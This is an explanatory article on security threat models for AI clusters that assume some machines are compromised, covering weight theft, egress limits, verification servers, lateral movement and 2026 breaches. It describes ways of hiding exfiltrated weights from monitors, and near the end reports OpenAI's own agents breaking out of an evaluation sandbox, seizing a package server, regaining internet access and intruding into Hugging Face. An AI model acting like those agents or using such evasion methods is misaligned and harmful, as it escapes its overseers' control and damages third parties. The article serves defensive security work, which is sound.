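# Security threat models that assume some machines in an AI data centre are compromised

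## What an AI cluster contains and what a threat model assumes about it

A security threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, what the attacker already controls, and which parts of a system the defender relies on. Companies that run AI data centres need one because they hold model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, which are unusually easy to abuse once copied. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Running a copy is also far cheaper than training the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

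Many threat models for AI data centres assume partial compromise, meaning that the attacker controls some machines but not all of them. A cluster has thousands of computers running software from many suppliers, and it is rarely all clean or all compromised for long. The defender would only have to keep intruders out if every machine were clean, and would have hardly any working technical controls if the attacker controlled them all.

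### The parts of a cluster

An AI cluster is a group of computers in a data centre, called hosts, that work on shared jobs over a fast network. Each host usually has several AI accelerators, which are chips, most often graphics processors, that do most of the arithmetic. The host's ordinary processor starts programs, supplies the accelerators with data and handles network traffic. An intruder with administrator rights on a host can normally read the data on its accelerators, so it makes sense to measure what an attacker controls by counting hosts.

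A frontier model is too large for the memory of one accelerator, so engineers split the weights across many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results at every step of the computation. Within a host or rack, recent links carry on the order of a terabyte per second for each accelerator. Between hosts, 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second is common, and at that rate a terabyte crosses in 20 seconds. Whole copies of a model routinely move within the cluster, so normal traffic would constantly trigger an alarm for large internal transfers.

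Training hosts compute the weights. They read data from storage, adjust the weights in small steps over weeks or months, and regularly save a full copy so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Storage therefore accumulates many copies of the weights, along with datasets, source code and logs. Inference servers hold the weights and produce the model's answers, and a popular model needs many of these servers. Copies also end up in unplanned places. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the practice was declining. RAND lists such extra, less secure copies among the ways to steal a model from a company with otherwise thorough security.

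The management plane is the set of systems that automatically install software on the hosts, configure and restart them, and schedule their jobs. It includes the job scheduler, the store of approved software, and usually a small controller in each host that can reinstall the machine even when its operating system is down. An intruder in the scheduler can affect more machines than an intruder on one inference server, because the scheduler can start a program on any machine it serves.

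Gateways connect the cluster to people. One serves users, typically through a programming interface (API) that accepts requests and returns answers. Another serves staff, who may need to launch a training run, examine a model or repair a fault. RAND points out that most of this work does not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a company can give staff a narrow software interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Software updates, customers' datasets and monitoring data also need routes across the edge of the cluster.

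Operators can choose how a cluster is laid out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, proposes a network with no outside connection. The network would contain "weight enclaves", smaller zones for the systems that need direct access to the weights, where only tested and signed code may run. Most research would happen outside the enclaves. The draft also treats each accelerator as a separate security domain that can deny access to its host machine. Current products fall short of this separation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area in the host's processor, for part of their protection.

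### One request in, one answer out

Suppose a user uploads a 10,000-word contract and asks for a 750-word summary. The user's device encrypts the request and sends it to the user gateway, which decrypts it, checks the account's key and quota, and passes the text to a group of inference servers with spare capacity. Software there converts the text into tokens, about four for every three words. The accelerators first process the whole contract, then generate the summary one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model, with intermediate results crossing the fast links. The server turns the tokens back into text, a filter may screen it, and the gateway encrypts the answer and returns it. Other systems write logs and billing records to storage.

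In this exchange, about 60 kilobytes came in, a summary of about 4.5 kilobytes went out, and the weights stayed in place. A two-terabyte model is more than 400 million times the size of that summary. Because of this gap, an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave per unit of time, is worth considering. Agents that work for hours produce far more text than a chat does, but a million tokens is still only a few megabytes.

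The user gateway is also the hardest part to remove. RAND assumes that commercial use requires models to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. The network in the SL5 draft is for model development, training and internal use, and Thiergart's talk left open whether a lab could keep serving a model at that level of security.

### What an attacker may want

A copy of the model's weights is the largest file an attacker is likely to want. Its size is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so a trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each, or one terabyte at one byte each. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models were reaching terabytes in size and would grow. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone has been able to download since July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The leading American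 labs do not publish their models' parameter counts. One or two terabytes is a prudent assumption for a defender to make for late 2026, because a smaller file is easier to steal and it is safer to underestimate the size than to overestimate it.

Other attackers want to use the machines. In "LLMjacking", criminals steal credentials for a company's AI services and resell the access. Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and cumulative charges of up to $1 million at some victims. Those victims were mostly ordinary businesses with accounts at AI providers. An intruder inside a lab's own cluster could run the lab's best model with the filters off, and would only need to get the model's answers out of the cluster.

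Sabotage may not require sending any data out of the cluster. An attacker can poison training data, plant a hidden behaviour in a model or quietly spoil a training run. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow as AI systems take over AI research, because a lab that loses days or weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. Thiergart concedes that the recovery time is unknown, so there is no agreed estimate of the harm.

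Other secrets are small. A cryptographic key can be 32 bytes long. A valuable training method may, in Thiergart's description, come down to a couple of lines of code, which an engineer can memorise and take away. Stealing even a small secret can give attackers wide access. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that attackers used an access key stolen at a supplier of Cursor, a maker of coding software, to reach several internal systems and customer data. They then distributed a malicious version of a popular extension through Cursor's marketplace.

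### The three parts of a threat model

Each of these aims calls for different defences, so a threat model first has to specify the aim. The second part is what the attacker already controls, and the third is the list of trusted components, which are those whose failure would break the security claim. A component is called "trusted" because the defender depends on it, even if there is no evidence that it is trustworthy.

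In a simple example, the attacker wants a copy of the weights, has full control of any one inference server, and cannot alter the management plane or the boundary device, the machine through which all traffic to the outside must pass. Encrypting the disks does little against this attacker, because the server must hold usable weights to answer requests. A limit enforced by the boundary device still works, because the threat model assumes the attacker cannot alter that device. Dropping the same assumption about the management plane changes which equipment the defence depends on. The attacker may then be able to take over every inference server, and perhaps reconfigure the boundary device too, unless its settings cannot be changed from the management plane.

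Designers can also shorten the list of components that must be trusted. For links between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. For its second-highest security level, RAND says a defender should not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and should build the critical protections into specialised hardware.

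### Assume breach

A threat model can assume that the attacker is still outside the network and controls nothing in it. Corporate networks long relied on roughly this assumption, with a firewall at the edge and little to stop an intruder from moving around behind it. The opposite practice, called "assume breach", is to design the system as if an intruder were already inside.

The idea has several sources. From 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, argued that the network edge no longer separated trusted parties from attackers. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who then ran the defensive side of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said publicly that the agency had to build its systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in. Microsoft later adopted the phrase "assume breach" for its cloud services and had in-house teams practise attacking them from the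 inside. In 2020 the US standards institute NIST published guidance on "zero trust", an architecture in which machines are not trusted just because they are on the internal network.

RAND recommends zero trust from the lowest of its five levels up. At the third level it adds an explicit rule that one must assume attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, because they are insiders, know of unpatched flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers. Every internal barrier built on this assumption also slows legitimate work. The rule doesn't specify how much of the system to assume an attacker controls, so the designer has to decide.

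### RAND's security levels and the SL5 adversary

RAND based its levels on interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights. Each level describes a system that can probably withstand a given class of attacker, though for SL5 RAND claims only that this is plausible. The last column gives the number of independent security layers RAND recommends, where it sets one.

| Level | Attacker | Typical examples | Layers |
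|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | – |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Skilled individuals, capable groups making a moderate effort | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions, in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies able to run over 100 such operations a year | 4 |
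| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations | 8 |

The layers are assume breach in numerical form, since there is no reason to build eight unless several may fail.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe the adversary more concretely, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation also has a state's infrastructure and access developed over decades. That access may matter more to a threat model than the money, because such an attacker could start with footholds already in place, for instance at a supplier. The draft also covers more than RAND's study, which dealt only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It includes research secrets and the data going into and out of models, and it counts sabotage as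 well as theft. It also treats a misaligned AI model as a form of insider, though this first version contains no measures specific to that threat.

Nobody has shown that a working AI company can meet this standard. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible, and the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group behind the draft, says that current best practice does not reach it. The group is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Thiergart's personal guess in May 2025, now a year and a half old, was that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

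The levels rank attackers by skill and resources but do not specify how many hosts an attacker would control on a given day, so two companies could both aim for SL4 with quite different assumptions about that number.

### The public record on stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026). No lab or government appears to have confirmed a theft of frontier weights in the year since. RAND does count one leading model of its time, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks began with people who had received the weights legitimately, so we can learn little from these leaks about intruders in data centres.

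The lack of publicly known thefts could mean that none have happened, or that a few went unnoticed or unannounced. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and sophisticated intruders often stay undetected for years.

Model capabilities have also been copied through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The answers leave through the user gateway like any others, while the weights stay in the cluster. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation.

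The 2026 incident closest to weight theft took place at Fireworks AI, the supplier in the Cursor case, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October, attackers used stolen internal credentials to reach customer accounts. Later that month, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own program on them. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company as confirming an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies that the affected data included unfinished model weights. These belonged to customers, and nothing suggests that they included a frontier lab's model.

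In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruder was a set of its own models, which had broken into the network during an evaluation.

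## Stating how many machines the attacker controls

The break-ins at Fireworks AI and Hugging Face both count as partial compromise, but so would an attacker taking over one inference server or the job scheduler for a whole cluster. To choose defences, a company needs to specify which machines the attacker controls and what the attacker can do from them.

### From one inference server to the whole building

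The table lists six assumptions, roughly from the weakest attacker to the strongest.

| The attacker controls | Can read | Can change | Can send out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inference server | The weights it holds, users' requests, stored credentials | Its answers and local logs | Whatever the network accepts from that server, including data hidden in answers |
| A limited set of hosts | Everything those hosts hold between them | Results that other hosts use | The same, with less from each host |
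| Every inference server | All deployed models and all live requests | Every answer that users receive | Data hidden anywhere in the service's output |
| Every host except the boundary devices | Everything in storage, including unreleased models and source code | Training runs, software updates, logs and alarms | As much as the boundary devices let through |
| The boundary devices too | The same | The egress limit and its records | As much as the cable can carry |
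| Physical access to the building | Disks, memory chips and cables | The hardware itself | Whatever a person can carry out |

An attacker who can get into a few inference servers can probably get into all of them, because operators usually install the same software on every one. A threat model that limits the attacker to ten servers out of a thousand should therefore include a reason why the attacker would stop there. Controlling more servers also helps the attacker stay unnoticed, because each one can leak less. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that is 200 megabytes per server.

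Losing control of the boundary devices makes a much bigger difference to an egress limit. An attacker with an unrestricted line of 100 gigabits per second could copy out a two-terabyte model in under three minutes.

The number of machines an attacker controls is a poor measure of physical access. A technician who can pull a disk out of one machine may control no running hosts, while a remote hacker may control all of them. A threat model should therefore treat physical access separately and specify which equipment a person can reach, for how long, and whether anyone searches them on the way out.

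### Published definitions of the attacker

Most research on weight theft starts after the attacker has compromised an inference server. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can already read the unencrypted weights on such a server, and does not specify how the attacker got in. It excludes physical insiders with USB drives. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers and collect them through fake user accounts.

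Brown and colleagues describe a single model server, but they allow for up to 200,000 fake accounts a day, out of 100 million users. One server among thousands would produce only a small share of the answers to those accounts. The upper figure therefore fits an attacker who controls most of the inference servers or can steer the fake accounts to the compromised ones.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has fully corrupted the inference server, controls every message it sends, and has an outside accomplice who can submit any queries. They exclude side channels, which are indirect leaks through, for example, message timing or a machine's power use. Their defence recomputes a random sample of answers on a separate verification server. The attacker must not have compromised that server, the logs of all requests and answers, the choice of which answers to check, or the source of random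 numbers for the model.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. The main text of the paper lets outside attackers choose the seeds in their queries, but an appendix requires that the attacker can neither choose nor influence them, because an attacker who steers the random draws can use them to send hidden data. A company that wants the full protection would have to follow the appendix and could not let customers set their own seeds.

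*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on far fewer trusted components. Greenblatt allows for an attacker who takes over all the inference servers, and even considers one who effectively controls every computer. The defence then depends on the building and the equipment around the outgoing cable. Counting the bytes that leave requires only one of several independent monitors to remain uncompromised. Preventing the attacker from signalling through the timing of messages may also require the computers that operate the cable to be uncompromised. Physical theft remains possible, and Greenblatt's examples include drilling through the walls and a small robot hidden in the building during construction.

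In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues do not say how many hosts the attacker controls. They set separate requirements for individual components, each assuming that something around the component has already failed. Accelerators must protect the weights even if the attacker controls the host, taps the links between chips or attacks the hardware physically. A hardware cap on data leaving the weight enclaves must hold even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

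If accelerators met that requirement, the number of compromised hosts would no longer indicate how much of the model an attacker could read. They do not yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and that current designs do not stop an attacker from extracting data by combining several permitted operations.

An attacker may also be able to read the weights without controlling any inference server. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers three such attackers. One controls a neighbouring host or virtual machine, another controls an accelerator on the same fast network, and a third attaches a device to the server's internal wiring. All three obtain raw bytes without the software's record of what is stored where. They don't need that record, because standard software keeps weights in large unbroken blocks and reads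 them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* is about rented machines in shared data centres. A lab that has a whole cluster to itself doesn't share it with other customers, but some of the lab's own hosts do other work and may be easier to break into.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), which describes the company's cloud service for AI requests from its devices, defines partial compromise unusually clearly for an attacker who wants users' data. An attacker who has compromised some of the servers, even by physical means, must not be able to direct a chosen person's requests to them. Each device therefore encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and the load balancer that proposes the group does not know whose request it is. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, so an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer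 requests by address.

Apple kept the requirement when it extended the service to Google's data centres and Nvidia's accelerators (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, 2026). It also began requiring the attestation of any component that could leak user data to rely on at least two independent vendors. Attestation is the hardware's signed statement about which software is running.

| Source | What the attacker starts with | What must stay out of the attacker's control |
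|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | A neighbouring host or accelerator, or physical access | The serving host, its operating system and drivers |
| Brown and colleagues | An inference server with readable weights | The inspection of outgoing traffic; the building |
| Rinberg and colleagues | A fully corrupted inference server and an accomplice outside | The verification server, logs and random numbers; the building |
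| Redwood Research | Up to every ordinary computer | The equipment on the outgoing cable; the building |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Depends on the component | The inside of the accelerators; the hardware cap |
| Apple | Some servers, including by physical attack | Most servers; at least one of the relay and the load balancer |

These differences make it risky to reuse a defence from one threat model in another. Jain and colleagues scramble the layout of weights in memory, which makes stolen bytes harder to reassemble. They acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the serving host's operating system can defeat this defence. Brown and colleagues assume from the start that the attacker has that control.

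### When the owner of the machines is the suspect

An international agreement to limit AI training would create the most extreme case. The state under inspection would own the hosts, the management plane, the boundary devices and the building, and the inspectors would suspect that state of cheating. They could not take a report from any of its machines at face value, because the state could have changed the software that produced it. Attestation would help only if the inspectors believed that the chip's maker had kept its signing keys secret from every government involved.

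The inspectors would have to rely on a few simple things they could examine themselves. For example, a passive optical splitter copies the light in a fibre and contains no software. It could feed a small recorder that gives the inspectors only hashes, which are short fingerprints that commit the owner to the data without revealing it. The inspectors could later choose some of these hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the original data in a closed environment on site, where both sides could check it against the hashes and repeat the computation. The owner would also need a threat model for the inspectors, because their recorder might be a spying device.

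A state that wants to cheat in secret is easier to deter than one that does not mind being caught. In 2007 the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced the term "covert adversary" for an attacker who cheats only if the chance of detection is low enough. If the owner has given a false account of one computing job in every 1,000, inspectors who check 5,000 jobs at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one false account. Such checks cover only recorded jobs, so they would miss a secret data centre. They also would not stop a state that was ready to break the agreement openly.

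### What the number means in theory

Computer scientists know exactly how many hostile machines a group can tolerate when its task is to reach agreement. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send different messages to different people. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent.

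Three generals cannot be sure to agree if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

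Larger groups have the same problem. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of m generals, which is impossible. Tolerating m hostile machines therefore requires at least 3m + 1 machines in total. With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and go with the majority. A group of 800 hosts could tolerate up to 266 hostile ones.

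The limit depends on what the traitors can do to messages. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can notice when a message is missing. If the generals can also sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. The limit also depends on the system's design. Yin, Martin and colleagues, in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, used one set of machines to put requests in order and another to carry them out. Up to half of the machines that carried out requests could then be faulty, compared with at most a third in earlier systems.

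None of these thresholds protects a secret. In slides on the same work, Yin and colleagues point out that running many copies of a service is bad for confidentiality. If four servers each hold the full weights, three clean ones can outvote a compromised one and still give users the right answer, but the attacker already has the model. If each server independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that the attacker gets the weights is 1% with one server and 3.9% with four. Voting could help against sabotage, although doing the same work four times would be very expensive for a large training run.

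The traitorous generals also stay the same throughout. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied an attacker who moves from machine to machine. In each round, the attacker infects new machines at the same rate as the defenders find infected ones. The attacker never controls more than a fixed fraction of the machines in one round, but over many rounds may control every machine at least once. They showed how a network under this attack can still compute correctly if it does enough redundant work.

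A threat model for a data centre needs a time period, because 40 hosts compromised at once and 40 compromised over a year are very different assumptions. The total over time matters more for theft, since cleaning a host does not take back what the attacker has already copied. Cryptographers deal with this by dividing a key into shares on several machines and regularly replacing all the shares, so that shares stolen in different months cannot be combined to recover the key. Brown and colleagues tried a similar idea on model weights, changing the form of the weights at intervals without changing the model's behaviour. They found a way to defeat this defence for a single layer of a small model, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

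Ostrovsky and Yung called it reasonable to assume that detection keeps up with infection. That seems optimistic for state intruders, who often go unnoticed for years. Instead of relying on detection, an operator can reinstall every host on a fixed schedule. This works only if the management plane, which does the reinstalling, is clean and the attacker has not hidden anything in the firmware.

### Why it matters which machines

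Suppose engineers split a model into eight parts and put each part on a different host. To serve all their users, they run 100 copies of this group, which makes 800 hosts, with 100 for each part. An attacker needs at least one host for every part, and the eight hosts can come from different groups.

Let f be the probability that the attacker controls any given host, independently of the others. All 100 hosts with a particular part are clean with probability (1 − f)^100, so the attacker has that part with probability 1 − (1 − f)^100. For all eight parts, the probability is

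(1 − (1 − f)^100)^8.

The third column of the table gives this result. The last column gives the probability, 1 − (1 − f)^800, that the attacker gets the whole model if compromising any one of the 800 hosts is enough.

| f | Compromised hosts, on average | Attacker needs a host for each part | Any one host is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | Less than one in 100 million | 55% |
| 1% | 8 | 2.6% | 99.97% |
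| 2% | 16 | 32% | Over 99.99% |
| 5% | 40 | 95% | Over 99.99% |

When the attacker needs all eight parts, the risk rises from 2.6% to 95% as f goes from 1% to 5%. Few security teams could tell from their own records whether f is closer to 1% or 5%. The result for small f also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the attacker had exactly eight random hosts, each would have to hold a different part, and the chance would be only about 0.25%. The 2.6% figure is higher because the number of compromised hosts varies, and most of the risk comes from cases where it is well above eight.

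Attackers also have no reason to choose hosts at random. One who knows the layout can get the complete model by compromising one group of eight hosts, 1% of the total. Another could control 700 hosts, or 87.5%, and still lack one part because all 100 hosts that hold it are uncompromised. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one. That is plausible, but an attacker with seven-eighths of a model and plenty of computing power might be able to train a replacement for the rest.

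The split protects the model only if each host can read just its own part. Inference servers load their weights from a storage system when they start, and the simplest arrangement is to give them all the same credential for it, so that any spare machine can replace a broken one. An intruder on any one host can then fetch all eight parts, which is the case shown in the last column of the table. Even at f = 0.1%, with less than one compromised host on average, the attacker gets the model more often than not. Apple describes the same weakness in traditional cloud services, where every application server has credentials for the entire database, so one compromised server can expose any user's data.

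Operators can fix this by giving each host a credential for its own part only. The protection then depends on how often hosts switch parts. If the operator assigned every host to a random part each day, an intruder who stayed on one host would see all eight parts after about 22 days on average. An intruder in the job scheduler would not have to wait, because the scheduler assigns the parts to hosts. In this cluster, controlling that one machine could therefore help an attacker more than controlling hundreds of inference servers.

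### Writing an assumption that evidence could refute

No finding could contradict the statement that an attacker controls "a small number of hosts", so nobody would ever have to revise it. The following template forces the writer to be more specific:

> During *period*, an attacker who wants *asset or effect* controls at most *number* of *kind of machine* at any one time, and at most *number* over the whole period. The attacker can use these machines to read *data*, change *data or settings*, send *traffic* and use *credentials*. The attacker does not control *trusted components* and cannot *excluded actions*. The assumption is wrong if *observation or test result*.

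For the cluster of 800 hosts, a company might fill it in like this:

> During 2027, an attacker who wants a complete copy of the model controls at most 40 of the 800 inference servers at any one time, and possibly all of them over the year. The attacker can read everything in these servers' memory, change any answer they produce, send any traffic the network accepts from them and use every credential stored on them. The attacker does not control the job scheduler, the storage system or the boundary devices, and cannot enter the building. The assumption is wrong if someone with administrator rights on one inference server can read another part of the weights from storage, start a job through the scheduler or change a setting on a boundary device. It is also wrong if investigators find that more than 40 servers were compromised at the same time.

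Under this assumption, splitting the model does not protect the weights from this attacker, because the attacker can choose eight suitable servers out of 40 or collect the parts over the year. The weights are safe only if the boundary devices keep them from leaving.

The company can test the claims about the scheduler, the storage system and the boundary devices by giving its own testers administrator rights on one inference server and seeing how far they get. If they succeed, the assumption is wrong, but a failure supports it less conclusively because a real attacker may have more time or know of a flaw that the testers do not.

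The number of compromised servers is harder to check, but a random sample can give some idea. If 40 of the 800 servers were compromised, examiners who thoroughly checked 57 at random would find about three on average. Finding seven or more would be strong evidence that the true number was above 40. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the attacker controlled fewer than 40. To be equally confident that the attacker controlled fewer than eight, they would have to examine about 250 and find none compromised. These figures assume that the examiners would recognise any compromised server they checked, which is least likely with the most capable attackers.

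## How control of one machine becomes control of many

A random sample of servers gives an estimate of how many an attacker controls on one day. That number can change within hours, because intruders commonly use one compromised server to take over others, which security engineers call lateral movement. The quickest ways to do this exploit something many servers share, such as an administrator's password, a scheduler or a software flaw. Assuming that at most 40 of the 800 servers are compromised therefore also means assuming that an attacker can't use what the servers share to take over more than 40.

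### Why the average misleads

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 hosts, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance per year of compromising each one. If the compromises are independent, the attacker will compromise about 10 hosts a year on average. The number will be between 5 and 15 in roughly nine years out of ten, and the chance of 100 or more in a year is below one in 10^60.

If one administrator account can also log in to every host, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of stealing it, the yearly chance of losing all 10,000 hosts rises from practically zero to 1%. The average number of hosts lost per year rises from 10 to 110, but in 99 years out of 100 the attacker still gets about 10, and in the other year gets all of them. A company could easily keep accurate records for decades without seeing any sign of the larger risk. Better patching that halved each host's own risk would not reduce the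 1% chance of losing them all through the stolen account.

The table compares this account with two alternatives. In the third row, the company divides the hosts into ten zones of 1,000, each with its own administrator account, and each account has its own 1% chance of being stolen. In the last row, the accounts are the same, but the administrator keeps all ten on one laptop, which an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over.

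| Administrator accounts | Hosts lost per year, on average | Chance of losing 1,000 or more | Chance of losing all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that opens more than one host | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One for all hosts | 110 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten, with independent thefts | 110 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Ten, all on one laptop | 110 | 1% | 1% |

Independent accounts make a large loss more frequent and a total loss almost impossible. This suits a company that mainly wants to keep its service running, but it can make the weights easier to steal, as with the four servers that each held a full copy. If every zone holds the full model, the chance of theft rises from 1% to 9.6% per year. Dividing the cluster protects the weights only if the company also keeps them out of most of the zones.

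In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which spread between machines using stolen credentials and a flaw in Windows, disabled almost the whole network of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its staff could restore the central directory of user accounts only because a power cut had taken one copy, in Ghana, offline.

### Credentials that open many machines

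When people log in to a machine, it usually keeps a temporary credential so that it can act for them elsewhere on the network. An intruder on the machine can use that credential on any other machine where the same person has administrator rights, then wait for more people to log in there. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) called this an "identity snowball attack" in *Heat-ray*. Their study is still the most detailed measurement of this kind of spread, although its login records date from March 2007. The records cover eight and a half days at an organisation with 197,631 machines.

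Researchers picked 1,000 starting machines at random from those where somebody had logged in. From 981 of them, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 others. The researchers also estimated the speed of spread from a sample of 100 machines, assuming in the defender's favour that each temporary credential disappeared immediately after the login. From half of these machines, an attacker could still have reached more than 700 others within a day.

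Dunagan and colleagues calculated these results without carrying out any attacks. They counted a machine as lost whenever the attacker had administrator rights on it, although a firewall would sometimes have blocked access, but they left out software flaws, which would have added more routes. An office network from 2007 also differs from an AI cluster, where few people log in to individual hosts. The finding about automation carries over best, because AI clusters depend even more on automated accounts. Some of the organisation's maintenance scripts logged in to many machines with one powerful account, so an intruder on any of those machines could have taken over all the others.

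*ModeLeak*, from Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and running models. Palo Alto Networks researchers deployed a model containing hostile code in their own test project. The platform ran it under a service account that could also read every other model deployed in the project, so the researchers could copy them all. The account had read-only rights, so they could not change anything, but read access is enough to steal a model. Google has since fixed the flaws.

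### Software, firmware and suppliers in common

An attacker who controls the management plane hardly needs to break into individual hosts. Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI jobs across a cluster, accepted jobs by default from anyone who could reach it, because its developers expected operators to keep it on a trusted network. Many operators left it open to the internet. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using such clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, in which the attackers used Ray's scheduling to spread from machine to machine. GitLab and then GitHub removed the attackers' code, but the attackers soon set up again elsewhere. A network rule in front of the scheduler would have kept them out of the clusters.

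Hosts also share most of their software, which operators install from one image, a ready-made copy of the operating system and programs. Most AI jobs run in containers, which are packaged programs that share the host's operating system. Containers commonly reach Nvidia's accelerators through Nvidia's Container Toolkit. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that could let a hostile container take full control of its host, and Nvidia released a fix. Wiz showed that such an attack was possible and did not report a real one, but every unpatched host that accepted outside customers' containers would have been exposed.

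Servers can also share a weakness in the small controllers that let staff restart them or reinstall their software remotely, because several server manufacturers use controller firmware from one company, AMI. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that allowed anyone who could reach such a controller over the network to bypass its login. In June CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were already using, but the listing did not include the extent of the attacks. Operators can greatly reduce this risk by putting the controllers on a separate network that ordinary hosts cannot reach.

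A supplier can connect companies that share no machines. The stolen Fireworks key, for example, gave attackers access to Cursor. A smaller leak helped outsiders use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming patterns, which they knew from a breach at Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI. They reportedly stuck to simple tasks to avoid notice. Access to a model does not by itself give control of the hosts it runs on.

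### How far intruders got in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a service that many of OpenAI's test machines shared. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, AI agents took a cybersecurity test on isolated machines that had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server. Many of the machines used the same credential for that server. On 26 June agents used the credential and a flaw in the server to become its administrators. A monitoring alert led staff to the test the next day, but they decided not to stop it. They found the compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials only after the server failed on 4 July.

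According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had rebuilt the server by 8 July, but agents regained internet access through it that day by another route. They then used Hugging Face customers' credentials, which they had found on the public internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

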